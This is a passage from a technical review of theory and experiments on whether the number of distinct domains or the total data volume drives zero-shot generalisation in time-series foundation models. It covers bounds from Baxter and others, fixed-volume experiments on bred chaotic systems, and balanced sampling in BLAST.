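A foundation model learns millions of parameters, so results about a single mean give only the intuition. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) introduced the two-stage model for learning in general, and called the population an environment of tasks. The learner looks for a set of candidate predictors that contains a good one for every training task. For example, it can learn neural network features that all tasks share, with a separate final layer for each task.

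Baxter proved that the learned set will also suit new tasks from the same environment if there are enough tasks and enough examples of each. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the average error on new tasks exceeds the average training error by no more than *ε* when

$$N \ge \frac{256}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{8C^*}{\delta}, \qquad n \ge \frac{256}{N\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{8C_N}{\delta}$$

and both *N* and *n* are at least 64/*ε*². The capacities *C*\* and *C*_N measure how many meaningfully different options the learner has, for the shared set and for the *N* predictors together. For *ε* = 0.1, on a loss scaled from 0 to 1, the minimum alone is 6,400 tasks with 6,400 examples each. LOTSA has only 105 datasets. These conditions are sufficient and not necessary, so their value lies in how the two requirements relate and not in the numbers.

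For neural network features, the number of tasks, *N*, must grow in proportion to *b*, the complexity of the possible features. The number of examples per task must grow in proportion to *a* + *b*/*N*, where *a* is the number a task would need if the right features were already known. Suppose *a* is 100 and *b* is 10,000. Ignoring constants, ten tasks would need 1,100 examples each, 100 tasks would need 200, and 1,000 tasks would need 110. *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* (2025) describes this as spreading the data needed to learn the shared representation across the tasks. Each task still needs at least *a* examples, however many tasks there are. Transformers trained on artificial regression tasks also show a threshold in the number of tasks.

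Baxter's result guarantees that the learned set contains a good predictor for the new task, but the learner still needs examples of that task to find it. A zero-shot forecaster gets no further training, though the history in its input can serve as those examples. *Transformers and Their Roles as Time Series Foundation Models* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer with suitable parameters can fit an autoregressive model to the series it receives, with each layer carrying out one step of gradient descent. It does not prove that pretraining finds those parameters.

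Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, studied a setting closer to zero-shot, with no labelled examples from the new domain. In their motivating case each patient is a domain and each cell in a blood sample is an example. Their predictor takes a cell's measurements together with the distribution of all the cells in the same sample. If training and test domains come independently from one population, the gap between training error and expected error on new domains is at most

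$$A\left(\frac{\log N + \log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)^{\alpha/2} + \frac{B}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where *A* and *B* depend on the method, the loss and the confidence level, and *α* is at most 1. The second term is the counterpart of *T*/*N*, and more examples per domain cannot reduce it. The first term arises because the method knows each domain's distribution only from *n* examples.

At fixed volume, adding domains can raise this bound. With 10,000 examples, *A*, *B* and *α* set to 1 and the logarithms ignored, the bound is 0.35 for 10 domains, 0.20 for 100 and 0.35 again for 1,000, when each domain has only ten examples. The actual error need not follow the bound, but the calculation shows how having too few examples per domain could cancel the benefit of diversity.

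The number of domains needed also depends on how varied the population is. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, measured this with a "domain shattering dimension" *d*. It is the size of the largest group of domains that the available predictors can split in every possible way into those they handle well and those they handle badly. If each training domain has enough data to estimate errors accurately, the share of unseen domains on which their method exceeds a chosen error is at most of order

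$$\frac{d\log^2 N + \log(1/\delta)}{N}$$

They also proved a nearly matching lower bound for a slightly enlarged family of domains. When all domains are similar enough, *d* is 1 and a few domains suffice, which agrees with the small-*T* case in the table.

*How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026) tries to sharpen the requirement on examples, but its result is dependable only where one predictor is best in every domain. It derives a minimum number of examples per domain that falls in proportion to 1/*N* towards a floor above zero, much like Baxter's *a* + *b*/*N*. The proof assumes that one predictor fitted to the pooled data has a training error no higher than separate predictors fitted to each domain. The opposite is generally true, since each separate predictor minimises the error in its own domain. If half the domains label every input 0 and the other half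 label it 1, a single predictor that sees only the input is wrong in half the domains however much data it has, while Zheng's bound on its training error tends to zero.

### When total volume counts

In the bounds of Baxter and of Blanchard and colleagues, extra examples from the same domains eventually stop helping. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, found conditions under which all *Nn* examples count. They assume that tasks share a representation and that each task applies its own simple function to it. After learning the representation from *N* tasks, the learner fits a new task from *m* labelled examples. Its excess error is at most of order

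$$\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{C(H) + N\,C(F)}{Nn}} + \sqrt{\frac{C(F)}{m}}$$

up to logarithmic factors. *C*(*H*) is the complexity of the representation, *C*(*F*) that of the task-specific functions, and *ν* measures task diversity, meaning how well the training tasks cover the features that a new task might need. The cost of learning the representation is divided by the full volume *Nn*, so once the tasks are diverse, more examples of the same tasks keep improving it.

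A case with two features shows how much extra data is needed to make up for less diversity. Suppose each of ten tasks depends on only one of the features, with equal strength. In the linear version of the theorem, *ν* is then proportional to the share of tasks that use the rarer feature. If five tasks use each feature, the share is 0.5. If nine use one and a single task uses the other, the share is 0.1 and the first term of the bound becomes five times larger. That term falls with the square root of *n*, so making up for the imbalance takes 25 times as many examples per task. If all ten tasks use the same feature, *ν* is zero and no amount of data is enough. The number of tasks is always ten, so diversity here refers to how well the tasks cover the two features, not how many tasks there are.

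An older bound by Maurer and colleagues falls only as 1/√*N*, however many examples each task has. Tripuraneni and colleagues acknowledge that this rate cannot be improved in the older, more general framework. Their own result requires diverse tasks, a model class that contains the true functions, and inputs that follow the same distribution in every task. The last condition is hard to meet with time series, because windows of river flow and road traffic differ in shape even after normalisation.

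*Near-optimal and Efficient First-Order Algorithm for Multi-Task Learning with Shared Linear Representation* (2026) considers *N* tasks in *d* dimensions that depend on *k* shared linear features, with *n* examples per task. When there are fewer tasks than dimensions, it lowers the error bound from order *dk*²/(*Nn*) to *dk*/(*Nn*), which matches the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. Beyond that point the bound becomes *k*/*n*, and only more examples per task reduce it. With 100 dimensions, for example, adding tasks stops lowering the bound after the hundredth. The bound covers the training tasks, so it does not directly apply to new ones.

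### Theorems for forecasting

Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, compared one global model for a whole set of series with a separate local model for each. They first proved that a global model can reproduce any forecasts the local models make, even if the series have nothing in common, because it can recognise each series from its history. They then bounded the error on future readings. For *K* independent series with an effective sample size of *n*_eff each, and a loss between 0 and 1,

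$$E_{\text{out}} < E_{\text{in}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log M + \log(2/\delta)}{2K n_{\text{eff}}}}$$

with probability at least 1 − *δ*, where *E*_in is the training error and *M* counts the functions the method can choose from. A global model that chooses from 1,000 functions has *M* = 1,000. Local models that each choose from 1,000 have *M* = 1,000ᴷ, because every combination is possible. For 100 series with an effective sample size of 25 and *δ* = 0.05, the square root is 0.05 for the global model and 0.37 for the local ones.

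The global model can therefore be much more complex than each local model. By the same bound, one autoregressive model that uses 1,200 past readings has the same risk of overfitting as 100 local models that use 12 each. The global model may need the extra readings to distinguish between series whose recent readings are identical.

Pooling shrinks the second term but can raise the training error on some datasets, which helps explain why TOTEM's generalist model gained on its two largest training datasets and mostly lost on the small ones. The theorem covers only the future of series in the training set, so it does not extend to zero-shot forecasting.

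Wu and colleagues analyse the error on new series, assuming that each training series has its own distribution, drawn at random from a population of distributions. Their bound on the error above the best achievable falls as 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of series, and does not shrink as the series get longer. Dependence within a series multiplies the bound by 1/(1 − *α*), where *α* is 0 for independent readings and grows as readings influence one another more. The theorem requires weak dependence, a condition that many hourly or daily series probably do not meet, though Wu and colleagues report that transformers can still forecast well in some cases where it fails.

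Applying this result requires deciding what counts as one draw. Wu and colleagues treat every series as a separate draw, although readings from a city's 100 sensors may all depend on the same commuters and weather. Adding the source as a third level accounts for this shared variation. With *G* sources and a variance *U* between them, the variance of the estimated mean is *U*/*G* + *T*/*N* + *S*/(*Nn*), where *N* now counts series. The 5,560 London households in Lag-Llama's corpus reduce the second and third terms but barely change the first, because they all come from one source.

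### Where the assumptions fail

The case for more domains depends most on the test domain coming from the same population as the training domains. Suppose the ten domains in the worked example come from the target's population, and the collector adds ten from another population whose average differs by *D*, keeping the volume at 10,000. The variance falls from 0.1004 to 0.0504, but the estimate shifts by *D*/2, which adds *D*²/4 to the squared error. The new domains make the estimate worse once *D* exceeds about 0.45, less than half the standard deviation between domains. Adding diversity can therefore make a corpus less useful for a particular target. Zheng's bound on new domains includes a term for the average distance between training and test distributions, which increasing *N* or *n* cannot remove.

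TOTEM's test sets include brain recordings. No one drew these recordings and traffic counts from a common population, so none of these theorems guarantees that adding traffic-like domains will help with brain recordings.

The argument is also weaker when domains are near-copies of one another, as with the four ETT datasets, which come from only two transformers. If the deviations of any two domains have correlation *c*, the between-domain variance is *T*(*c* + (1 − *c*)/*N*), which never falls below *Tc*. With *T* = 1 and *c* = 0.5, going from ten domains to twenty lowers the variance only from 0.55 to 0.525. Simulated chaotic systems avoid much of this problem because an experimenter can fix the volume and choose how many distinct systems to include.

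The model must also work for all the domains at once. *Multi-Task Learning of Conditional Mean Operators* (2026) analyses dynamical systems, which evolve by fixed rules, and finds that sharing a representation across *N* of them divides the main error term by √*N*. Sharing also adds an approximation error, which is small only if the systems have their dominant structure in common.

Even when a suitable predictor exists, ordinary training may not choose it. Dwork and colleagues give an example with two predictors. One has an error rate of 0.3 in every domain, and the other has an error rate of 0 in half the domains and 0.5 in the rest, for an average of 0.25. Training on the pooled data selects the second because its average is lower, even though it is no better than guessing in half the domains. Dwork and colleagues' guarantee applies to a method that minimises the error in the worst training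 domain, whereas the foundation models described so far minimise an average over their training windows.

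## Experiments that fix the volume and vary the number of systems

Simulated dynamical systems make it possible to test these predictions directly. A set of differential equations usually defines such a system. The best-known chaotic example is the model of atmospheric convection that Edward Lorenz published in 1963:

$$\dot{x} = 10(y - x), \qquad \dot{y} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \dot{z} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z$$

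A computer can solve these equations forward in time from almost any starting values of *x*, *y* and *z*, producing a trajectory that consists of three linked time series. A second starting point gives a second trajectory from the same system. The gap between two nearby trajectories grows roughly as $e^{\lambda t}$, where *λ*, the Lyapunov exponent, is about 0.9 for this system. After 15 time units, an initial difference of one millionth has grown to about one, and soon afterwards the trajectories no longer match in detail. Yet both trace the same two-winged shape, the system's attractor, and in the long run they spend the same share of time in each part of it.

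New starting points therefore add volume and new equations add diversity, so an experimenter can use more equations with fewer starting points for each and keep the total number of time points the same. This was not possible in the TOTEM comparison.

### Breeding 20,000 systems from 129

Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025), in *Panda*, ran this experiment with a forecasting model for chaotic systems. They needed far more systems than the literature contained, so they started from 129 published ones, the founders, and bred new systems from them:

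1. A program draws two founders at random and adds random noise to their parameters.
2. It couples the two in one direction. The driver *x* follows its own equation, while the response *y* follows a mixture of both, with constants *κ* that bring the two parts to a similar strength:

$$\dot{x} = f_a(x), \qquad \dot{y} = \kappa_b f_b(y) + \kappa_a f_a(x)$$

3. It simulates the pair and discards it if the trajectory settles at a point, escapes to infinity or repeats in a regular cycle. Nearby trajectories must also move apart, as they do in chaos.
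4. It discards systems that fail two standard tests of stationarity, which check that a series' statistical behaviour does not drift over time.

This produced about 20,000 training systems. Each trajectory has 4,096 time points and covers about 40 cycles of the system's dominant rhythm. Lai and colleagues had randomly set aside 20 of the 129 founders for testing and kept them and all their descendants out of training. Their descendants formed a test set of about 9,300 systems.

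They then built eight training sets, each with about 20,000 trajectories, or 82 million time points. The most diverse set has about 20,000 systems with one trajectory each. Each further set keeps half the systems of the one before and doubles the number of trajectories per system, until the last has about 156 systems with 128 trajectories each.

Lai and colleagues trained a model on each of the eight sets and tested all the models on the same held-out systems. The zero-shot error fell as the number of training systems rose. Differences in volume or in the general type of data cannot explain this, because every set had the same volume and all the systems came from one generator.

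### The size of the effect

*A Pretrained Model for Bayesian Filtering in Heterogeneous Dynamical Systems* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports exact figures from an experiment on a different task, filtering. Filtering means estimating a system's current state from noisy readings up to the present, as a navigation system does when it works out a vehicle's position from imprecise signals.

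They used the training sets that the Panda laboratory had released for its own experiment and added random noise to every trajectory. The noise had a standard deviation between 15% and 75% of the series' own. They trained a model from scratch on each of the eight sets, with the same architecture and ten passes through the data. They then tested the models on 172,599 windows of 200 time points from 8,219 held-out trajectories.

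The error measure is the root mean square error divided by the standard deviation of the true series. Using the noisy readings themselves as estimates would give an average error of about 0.37.

| Training systems | Target trajectories per system | Actual training trajectories | Mean error | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 164 | 128 | 19,101 | 0.3086 | 0.2624 |
| 328 | 64 | 19,806 | 0.2804 | 0.2417 |
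| 656 | 32 | 19,672 | 0.2661 | 0.2270 |
| 1,312 | 16 | 19,534 | 0.2554 | 0.2174 |
| 2,623 | 8 | 19,369 | 0.2479 | 0.2102 |
| 5,245 | 4 | 19,357 | 0.2426 | 0.2050 |
| 10,490 | 2 | 19,349 | 0.2417 | 0.2051 |
| 20,980 | 1 | 20,702 | 0.2366 | 0.1996 |

The mean error falls by 23% and the median by 24% between the first row and the last. The model trained on 164 systems removes about a sixth of the error in the raw readings, while the one trained on 20,980 removes more than a third.

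Most of the fall in mean error comes early, with 84% of it achieved by 2,623 systems. The first doubling of systems lowers the error by 9% and the last by 2%. The last comparison is biased slightly in favour of diversity, because the final set also has 7% more trajectories than the one before it.

Fan and colleagues fitted a curve to each column of errors, where *N* is the number of training systems:

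$$\text{mean} = 0.2346 + 1.7555\,N^{-0.6227}, \qquad \text{median} = 0.1961 + 1.0957\,N^{-0.5496}$$

The first number in each formula is a floor that the error approaches as *N* grows. According to the fit, the mean error would fall to 0.2346 with unlimited systems, less than 1% below the best measured value. Some of that floor must come from the noise, which hides information that no model can recover. The error above the floor shrinks more slowly than the 1/*N* rate of the two-level model. Eight points are too few to estimate the floor precisely, and the curve describes only one generator and one model size.

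The result supports Panda's finding with a different architecture and a different task. The two experiments are not fully independent, because they used the same family of training sets. If the 160 or so systems in the smallest set were unusually poor training material, both curves would look steeper than they should.

### More trajectories from the same systems

These experiments vary the number of systems at fixed volume, and the converse is to add trajectories from the same systems. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did both in *ChaosNexus*, using their own forecasting model trained on the Panda corpus. Adding systems substantially improved zero-shot forecasts, whereas adding time points from a fixed set of systems did not significantly improve them. They concluded that generalisation depends on the number of systems in the corpus and not on the number of trajectories from each.

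The description of the second test is inconsistent. According to the text, the total number of time points stayed constant as the number of systems grew, but according to the plot's caption, the number of trajectories per system stayed constant. If the caption is right, volume grew along with diversity, and the test was not a fixed-volume experiment. The conclusion could still hold, since volume alone had made little difference in the first test.

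Fan and colleagues found a clearer benefit from extra trajectories. They held the number of systems at 20,471 and raised the maximum number of trajectories per system from 1 to 16, which increased the total number of trajectories from 20,471 to 301,873. Averaged over three training runs, the mean error fell by 7.2% and the median by 9.2%. More than 90% of the fall in the mean came from the first eight trajectories per system, and going from 12 to 16 lowered it by only 0.1%.

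Part of this gain may have come from longer training. Every model made ten passes through its data, so the model with the largest set probably took almost 15 times as many training steps as the one with the smallest. The extra trajectories may also have added variety. Fan and colleagues used a corpus whose name describes it as a "mixed-period" version of the Panda data. In their own mixed-period data, Lai and colleagues varied the number of cycles in a trajectory from 20 to 100. A second trajectory could then show the same attractor at a different speed, which is a new pattern for a network that takes only a fixed number of time points as input.

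Limited precision may also explain the disagreement. Liu and colleagues report an average error of 68.9 ± 3.1 (95% confidence interval) for their full model, so a benefit of two or three per cent would have been hard to detect.

The value of extra volume also depends on how many systems the corpus already has. In Fan and colleagues' results, the last doubling of systems at fixed volume lowered the mean error by 2.1%, while going from one trajectory per system to two lowered it by 2.8%. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different corpora and averaged their errors differently, and the second also doubled the amount of data. Still, it suggests that once a corpus has about 20,000 systems with one trajectory each, more data from the same systems can help about as much as more systems. The large advantage of diversity appears when the corpus has only a few hundred systems,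 with more than 60 trajectories each.

### The attractor explanation

Lai and colleagues explain their result by distinguishing the statistical and topological information that a trajectory provides about its attractor. The statistical information is how much time the system spends in each region, and every additional trajectory improves that estimate. The topological information consists of the features of the attractor's shape that survive bending and stretching, such as its holes and the way its loops wind around one another. A long enough trajectory already contains all of these features, so another from the same system only repeats them.

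A short trajectory of Lorenz's system might circle only one wing, while a longer one shows both wings and how the state crosses between them. Further trajectories show more precisely how often it crosses, but they do not reveal a shape with three wings, which a new equation can produce.

This would also explain why in-domain and zero-shot results can differ. More precise knowledge of the Lorenz attractor should help a model forecast the Lorenz system, while training on attractors of many shapes should be more useful for forecasting an unfamiliar one. Lai and colleagues offer this as a partial explanation, but their experiment does not test it directly. They did not measure the topological information in each training set or how much the extra trajectories helped on the training systems. If the explanation is right, the set with 128 trajectories per system should do best on those systems.

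### How few systems can be enough

DynaMix, introduced in *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics* (Hemmer and Durstewitz, 2025), suggests that a model can generalise well from far fewer systems. According to Lai and colleagues, it was trained on three-dimensional systems from the same pool of founders that they used for breeding. That means at most 129 systems, less than 1% of Panda's number. DynaMix combines several small recurrent networks, which update an internal state one time step at a time, and an encoder selects among them based on the history of the series.

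Two groups compared DynaMix with Panda on Panda's held-out systems and got different results. Both gave the models 512 past time points and used the symmetric mean absolute percentage error, which divides each error by the size of the actual and forecast values. Over a 128-step forecast, Lai and colleagues report a median of 27.6 for Panda and 47.1 for DynaMix. Liu and colleagues report averages of 69.6 for Panda and 70.4 for DynaMix. Some of the difference may arise because one group reports medians and the other averages. Lai and colleagues caution that DynaMix works better with a longer history than their test allowed.

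DynaMix has a clearer advantage in very long forecasts, where no model can predict individual values and the aim is to stay on the right attractor. Lai and colleagues extended forecasts to 3,584 steps, discarded the first 1,536 and measured how far the distribution of the remaining states diverged from the true one. The divergence was 3.5 for DynaMix and 15.3 for Panda, whose long forecasts tend to flatten towards the average. It was 7.0 for Chronos, a general forecasting model that they had further trained on the 20,000 systems.

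Training on about a hundred systems may therefore be enough for a model with a suitable architecture to reproduce an unfamiliar attractor's long-run behaviour. But the models differ in design as well as in training data, so DynaMix's success does not contradict the fixed-volume results. The pool of founders also includes the 20 that Lai and colleagues held out from Panda, so DynaMix could have trained on parents of the test systems, which may have given it an advantage.

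### How new the test systems are

Panda's own test systems may be less novel than the word "unseen" suggests. Lai and colleagues define a descendant as any system with a given founder as its driver or its response, so a test system needs only one held-out parent, and the other can be a founder that also appears in training. The share of test systems, about 32% of the total, fits this reading. If the program paired 129 founders at random, about 29% of all systems would have at least one of the 20 held-out founders as a parent, and only 2% would have two.

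A shared parent matters because bred systems resemble their parents. Lai and colleagues measured the difference between pairs of attractors with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is larger when two distributions differ more. It averaged 5.4 between a bred system and its response parent and 9.0 between a bred system and an unrelated founder, although individual pairs varied widely. A test system whose response parent was also used in training would probably resemble the training data somewhat.

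The training sets also differ less in diversity than in number of systems. With 20 founders held out, 109 remain for training. The 156 systems in the smallest set have 312 parents, counting repeats. If the program drew these parents at random, with each founder equally likely, they would include about 103 of the 109 founders, so the smallest set would have almost as many founders as the largest.

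The larger sets mainly add more combinations of founders and more parameter settings. There are fewer than 12,000 ways to choose a driver and a response from 109 founders, so many of the 20,000 systems must share both parents and differ only in their parameters. The average divergence between two such siblings is 3.4, compared with 7.1 for systems with different parents. New combinations of existing founders were enough to improve forecasts, but no one has yet measured the effect of adding new founders at fixed volume.

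### From simulated systems to real series

The theory in the previous section requires training and test domains to come from the same population. The breeding procedure comes close to ensuring that, but in real forecasting the two seldom match this way. Lai and colleagues tested Panda on recordings of a double pendulum, a crawling worm and electronic circuits, and it outperformed a version of Chronos. Because both models had been trained on the same simulated systems, the comparison is better evidence about architecture than about diversity. For the eight models in the fixed-volume experiment, they report errors only on simulated systems.

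Liu and colleagues found that models trained on simulated chaos forecast weather-station records better than general models trained on much larger corpora. Since weather is also chaotic, this is evidence that the type of data matters, but it doesn't show how many systems such a model needs to train on.

Extra volume is also less useful in these simulations than it would be in most real data, because the equations never change during a simulation and the stationarity tests remove any system whose behaviour drifts. The least diverse training set contains 128 trajectories of 40 cycles each for every system. Those 5,120 cycles are equivalent to 14 years of data with a daily cycle.

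A real sensor's record, by contrast, can gain new statistical patterns as it gets longer, even though it still comes from one source. Pedestrian counts in Melbourne that end in 2019 contain no lockdown, so one more year of data adds a pattern absent from the previous decade. New transport lines, changes in working hours and sensor replacements can have similar effects. The finding that more time points from the same systems add little therefore applies to long real records only to the extent that their patterns repeat.

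New real sources may add less than new simulated ones. Traffic in a second city has much the same daily and weekly rhythm as in the first, whereas the breeding program can keep producing new combinations. Real corpora also have fewer sources. Even LOTSA has fewer datasets than there are systems in the smallest of these training sets.

The fitted curves can't be extended to a real corpus of a few dozen sources, so their steepness at the low end doesn't show that such a corpus would gain even more from diversity. For 20 systems, the formula gives a mean error of about 0.51, which is worse than accepting the noisy readings.

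## Experiments that resample the same real data

Researchers rarely know how many systems generated a set of real series, so they cannot repeat the fixed-volume experiment on real data exactly. They can approximate it by keeping one raw corpus and changing how often they sample each kind of pattern. They then train the same network from scratch under each sampling rule, with the same amount of training, and compare the errors.

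Resampling adds no new real data. A corpus with 500 kinds of pattern still has 500 under every sampling rule, but the balance between them changes, and with it the effective number of patterns the model trains on. Some experiments also weight patterns by difficulty, and one blends existing series into new ones, so their gains can have different causes.

### Three rules for drawing a window

The sampling rule matters because raw data can be unbalanced, as they are in BLAST. Shao and colleagues collected 321 billion observations in about 40 million series, and three datasets hold 88.2% of the total. Long series add to the imbalance because each yields more windows than a short one.

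Naive sampling gives every window the same probability. If *W* is the set of all windows,

$$P(w) = \frac{1}{|W|}$$

so the three largest datasets would supply roughly 88% of the training examples. Stratified sampling first picks one of the *N* datasets and then a window from that dataset's set, *W*ₙ:

$$P(w) = \frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{|W_n|}$$

Some developers make a similar correction. *FlowState*, for example, describes a model that trains on fewer series from very large datasets.

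Stratified sampling works well if each dataset contains one pattern. Shao and colleagues proposed balanced sampling for the more common case where it doesn't. Their rule sorts series into *G* groups by statistical pattern, whatever dataset they come from. It picks a group, then one of the *K*_g series in that group, then one of the windows *W*ₛ in that series:

$$P(w) = \frac{1}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{K_g}\cdot\frac{1}{|W_s|}$$

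Suppose a corpus has three datasets and a million windows. The first dataset has 90 electricity meters with 10,000 windows each, and the second has 10 traffic sensors with 9,000 each. All the meters and nine of the traffic sensors follow a regular daily cycle, but the tenth sensor, on a road to a stadium, records only occasional spikes. The third dataset has 10 rivers with slow seasonal swings and 1,000 windows each. The three rules divide the training as follows:

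| Pattern | Naive | Stratified | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily cycle (99 series) | 98.1% | 63.3% | 33.3% |
| Occasional spikes (1 series) | 0.9% | 3.3% | 33.3% |
| Seasonal swings (10 series) | 1.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Effective number of patterns | 1.04 | 1.95 | 3 |

The probability of drawing a particular window from the stadium sensor is 1 in 1,000,000 under naive sampling, 1 in 270,000 under stratified sampling and 1 in 27,000 under balanced sampling. Over a million draws, balanced sampling would draw each of that sensor's windows about 37 times. If the sensor is faulty, a third of the training draws would be faulty data. Balanced sampling is therefore a disadvantage when a rare pattern has few examples or consists of noise.

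### How BLAST groups the series

Shao and colleagues describe each series by seven statistical properties. They divide every measurement into categories:

| Property | What it measures | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | Whether statistical behaviour stays stable | 2 |
| Trend | Direction, and strength | 3 + 20 |
| Seasonality | Number of cycles, up to three, and their strength | 4 + 10 |
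| Volatility | Standard deviation divided by the mean | 6 |
| Scedasticity | Whether the variance changes over time | 2 |
| Memorability | How long past values keep their influence (the Hurst exponent) | 10 |
| Anomaly | Share of readings more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean | 4 |

There are 61 categories in total. Each series becomes a list of 61 numbers, with a 1 for every category it falls into and a 0 elsewhere. The distance between two series is the number of positions at which their lists differ. The UMAP algorithm then places the series on a two-dimensional map, keeping similar ones close together. A 100 by 100 grid divides the map, and each occupied cell counts as one pattern. With 40 million series and at most 10,000 cells, an occupied cell holds at least 4,000 series on average.

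The grouping is fairly crude. The distance only records whether two series fall in different categories, so two series in neighbouring categories of trend strength are as far apart as two at opposite extremes. Volatility depends on where the measurement scale has its zero, so converting temperatures from Celsius to kelvin changes it, although the shape would be the same to a forecaster that normalises its input. Computing the seven properties also took eight days on 128 processor threads.

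The map has gaps where no series fall, and Shao and colleagues fill some of them by mixing. For each training example, a program draws a number *k* from 1 to 3, picks *k* cells at random and takes a sample from each. It then adds the samples using random weights that sum to 1:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i x_i$$

A blend of 60% traffic and 40% river flow, for instance, has a daily cycle on top of a slow swing. Two-thirds of the training examples are blends that no sensor recorded. Mixing adds diversity in the strict sense because it creates new patterns, while grid sampling only changes the proportions of existing ones.

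### The controlled comparison

To isolate the effect of sampling, Shao and colleagues trained the base version of TimeMoE three times on the same raw data, once under each sampling rule. With balanced sampling, the model reached a given validation loss in about 35% of the steps it needed under the other two rules. The validation set combined data from all three rules, so it probably included blended series of a kind that only the balanced model had trained on, which may have given it some advantage.

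They also measured the MAE on the four ETT datasets and repeated the training with only one of the two techniques. Averaging their published scores over four forecast horizons gives:

| Training data | ETTh1 | ETTh2 | ETTm1 | ETTm2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive sampling | 0.447 | 0.435 | 0.439 | 0.362 | 0.421 |
| Stratified sampling | 0.440 | 0.429 | 0.432 | 0.354 | 0.414 |
| Mixing without the grid | 0.436 | 0.431 | 0.428 | 0.354 | 0.412 |
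| Grid without mixing | 0.432 | 0.403 | 0.413 | 0.337 | 0.396 |
| Balanced sampling (both) | 0.413 | 0.392 | 0.400 | 0.327 | 0.383 |

Balanced sampling has an average error 9% lower than naive sampling and 7% lower than stratified sampling. The grid alone accounts for about two thirds of the gain over naive sampling, so most of that gain comes from balance between real series. Mixing alone lowers the error by 2%, and the rest of the gain comes from combining mixing with the grid. Stratified sampling, which balances by dataset label, lowers the error by less than 2% compared with naive sampling.

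Shao and colleagues also tried grids from 10 by 10 to 5,000 by 5,000, and the very coarse and very fine ones did worse than those in between. The finest grid has 25 million cells for 40 million series, so it comes close to giving every series equal weight. Its weaker result suggests that the benefit depends on grouping similar series, not just on preventing long series from dominating.

The test is narrow, however, because the four ETT datasets are closely related. Shao and colleagues also do not report how much results vary between training runs. They used the same datasets to compare grid sizes, which would favour balanced sampling if they chose the 100 by 100 grid based on that comparison.

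The type of data could also explain part of the gain. *QUALS* (Li, Shao et al., 2026) mapped several corpora and benchmarks with a different method. ETT and Weather covered only 2% to 4% of the pattern space, and BLAST was still concentrated in the same regions. So balanced sampling may have helped partly by drawing more series that resemble the test data.

### A fifth of the tokens, but a different corpus

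BLAST's best-known result comes from a less controlled comparison. TimeMoE retrained on BLAST scored an average MSE of 0.325 on six benchmarks after processing 78.6 billion tokens, while the original scored 0.341 after processing 419.4 billion. The retraining used 8 graphics processors, compared with 128 for the original.

The two models differ in their raw data as well as in sampling, because the original trained on Time-300B. The saving in tokens came entirely from smaller batches. The original processed 1,024 examples per step and the retrained model 192, and the token counts have the same ratio, so both models took the same number of steps, about 100,000.

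The models that Shao and colleagues trained on the smaller budget with naive and stratified sampling had average MAEs of 0.421 and 0.414 on ETT, both worse than the original's 0.402. The extra volume from the original's larger batches may therefore have helped it, but balanced sampling more than made up for the smaller budget. Nobody trained a balanced version on 419 billion tokens, so the comparison does not show whether extra volume would still help once the data are balanced.

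Shao and colleagues also retrained Moirai and Chronos and tested all the models on 43 GIFT-Eval tasks that were absent from BLAST, Time-300B and LOTSA. MASE fell by 11% and 14% for the two sizes of TimeMoE, by 7% and 9% for Moirai, and by 0.5% and 4% for Chronos. TimeMoE had originally used naive sampling, while Moirai and Chronos had used a form of stratified sampling, so the model with the least balanced training improved most. Chronos had also introduced the mixing technique that BLAST adapts.

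The results for Chronos differ between papers, though. Shao and colleagues give the small version a MASE of 0.738 after training on BLAST, a 0.5% improvement over the original model, but Li, Shao and colleagues report 0.684 for the same combination, a 7% improvement. Both give nearly the same score for the original model, so the difference probably comes from the retraining.

Later models have also used balanced sampling. *Zeus* (2026) applies it to a corpus of about 300 billion observations, with synthetic data making up a tenth of the sampled sequences, and reports faster convergence and better performance.

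### Weighting patterns by how slowly a model learns them

A model can train equally on every pattern and still learn some of them much more slowly. Li, Shao and colleagues, whose team overlaps with BLAST's, therefore balance the patterns first and then weight them by difficulty. Their raw corpus has 239 billion time points from GIFT-Eval Pretrain and synthetic series. By their count, climate data make up 87% of GIFT-Eval Pretrain. The method has three stages:

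1. A network learns a codebook of 2,048 short shapes, much as TOTEM's tokenizer does, and summarises each series by the shapes it contains. This replaces BLAST's hand-picked statistics.
2. A program divides the space of summaries into 2,499 bins and takes 8,000 stretches of 4,096 readings from each, about 82 billion time points in total.
3. A small Chronos model trains equally on all the bins while a program records *r*ᵢ, the speed at which the validation loss falls in bin *i*. An algorithm then looks for sampling weights *w*ᵢ that make the product *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ as equal as possible across bins.

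If the loss falls by 0.04 per epoch in one bin and by 0.01 in another, weights of 20% and 80% make the product of weight and speed equal in both. Measured speeds are noisy and change during training, so Li, Shao and colleagues use reinforcement learning to find the weights instead of calculating them directly. In their test with Chronos models, the slowest patterns reached a target loss with 87% fewer steps than under equal weights, while the fastest hardly changed.

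By removing one stage at a time, they separated the effect of balance from that of difficulty. The scores below are average MSEs on the four ETT datasets and Weather:

| Training data | Chronos-Bolt small | Chronos-Bolt base | TimeMoE base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling from the codebook, without bins | 0.342 | 0.338 | 0.326 |
| Balanced bins | 0.333 | 0.335 | 0.319 |
| Balanced bins and difficulty weights | 0.326 | 0.329 | 0.315 |

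Balanced bins lower the error by 1% to 3%, and difficulty weights lower it by a further 1% to 2%, though the weights raised TimeMoE's MSE on Weather from 0.242 to 0.248. The first row already uses the learned codebook, so balanced bins might lower the error more when compared with naive sampling of the raw corpus.

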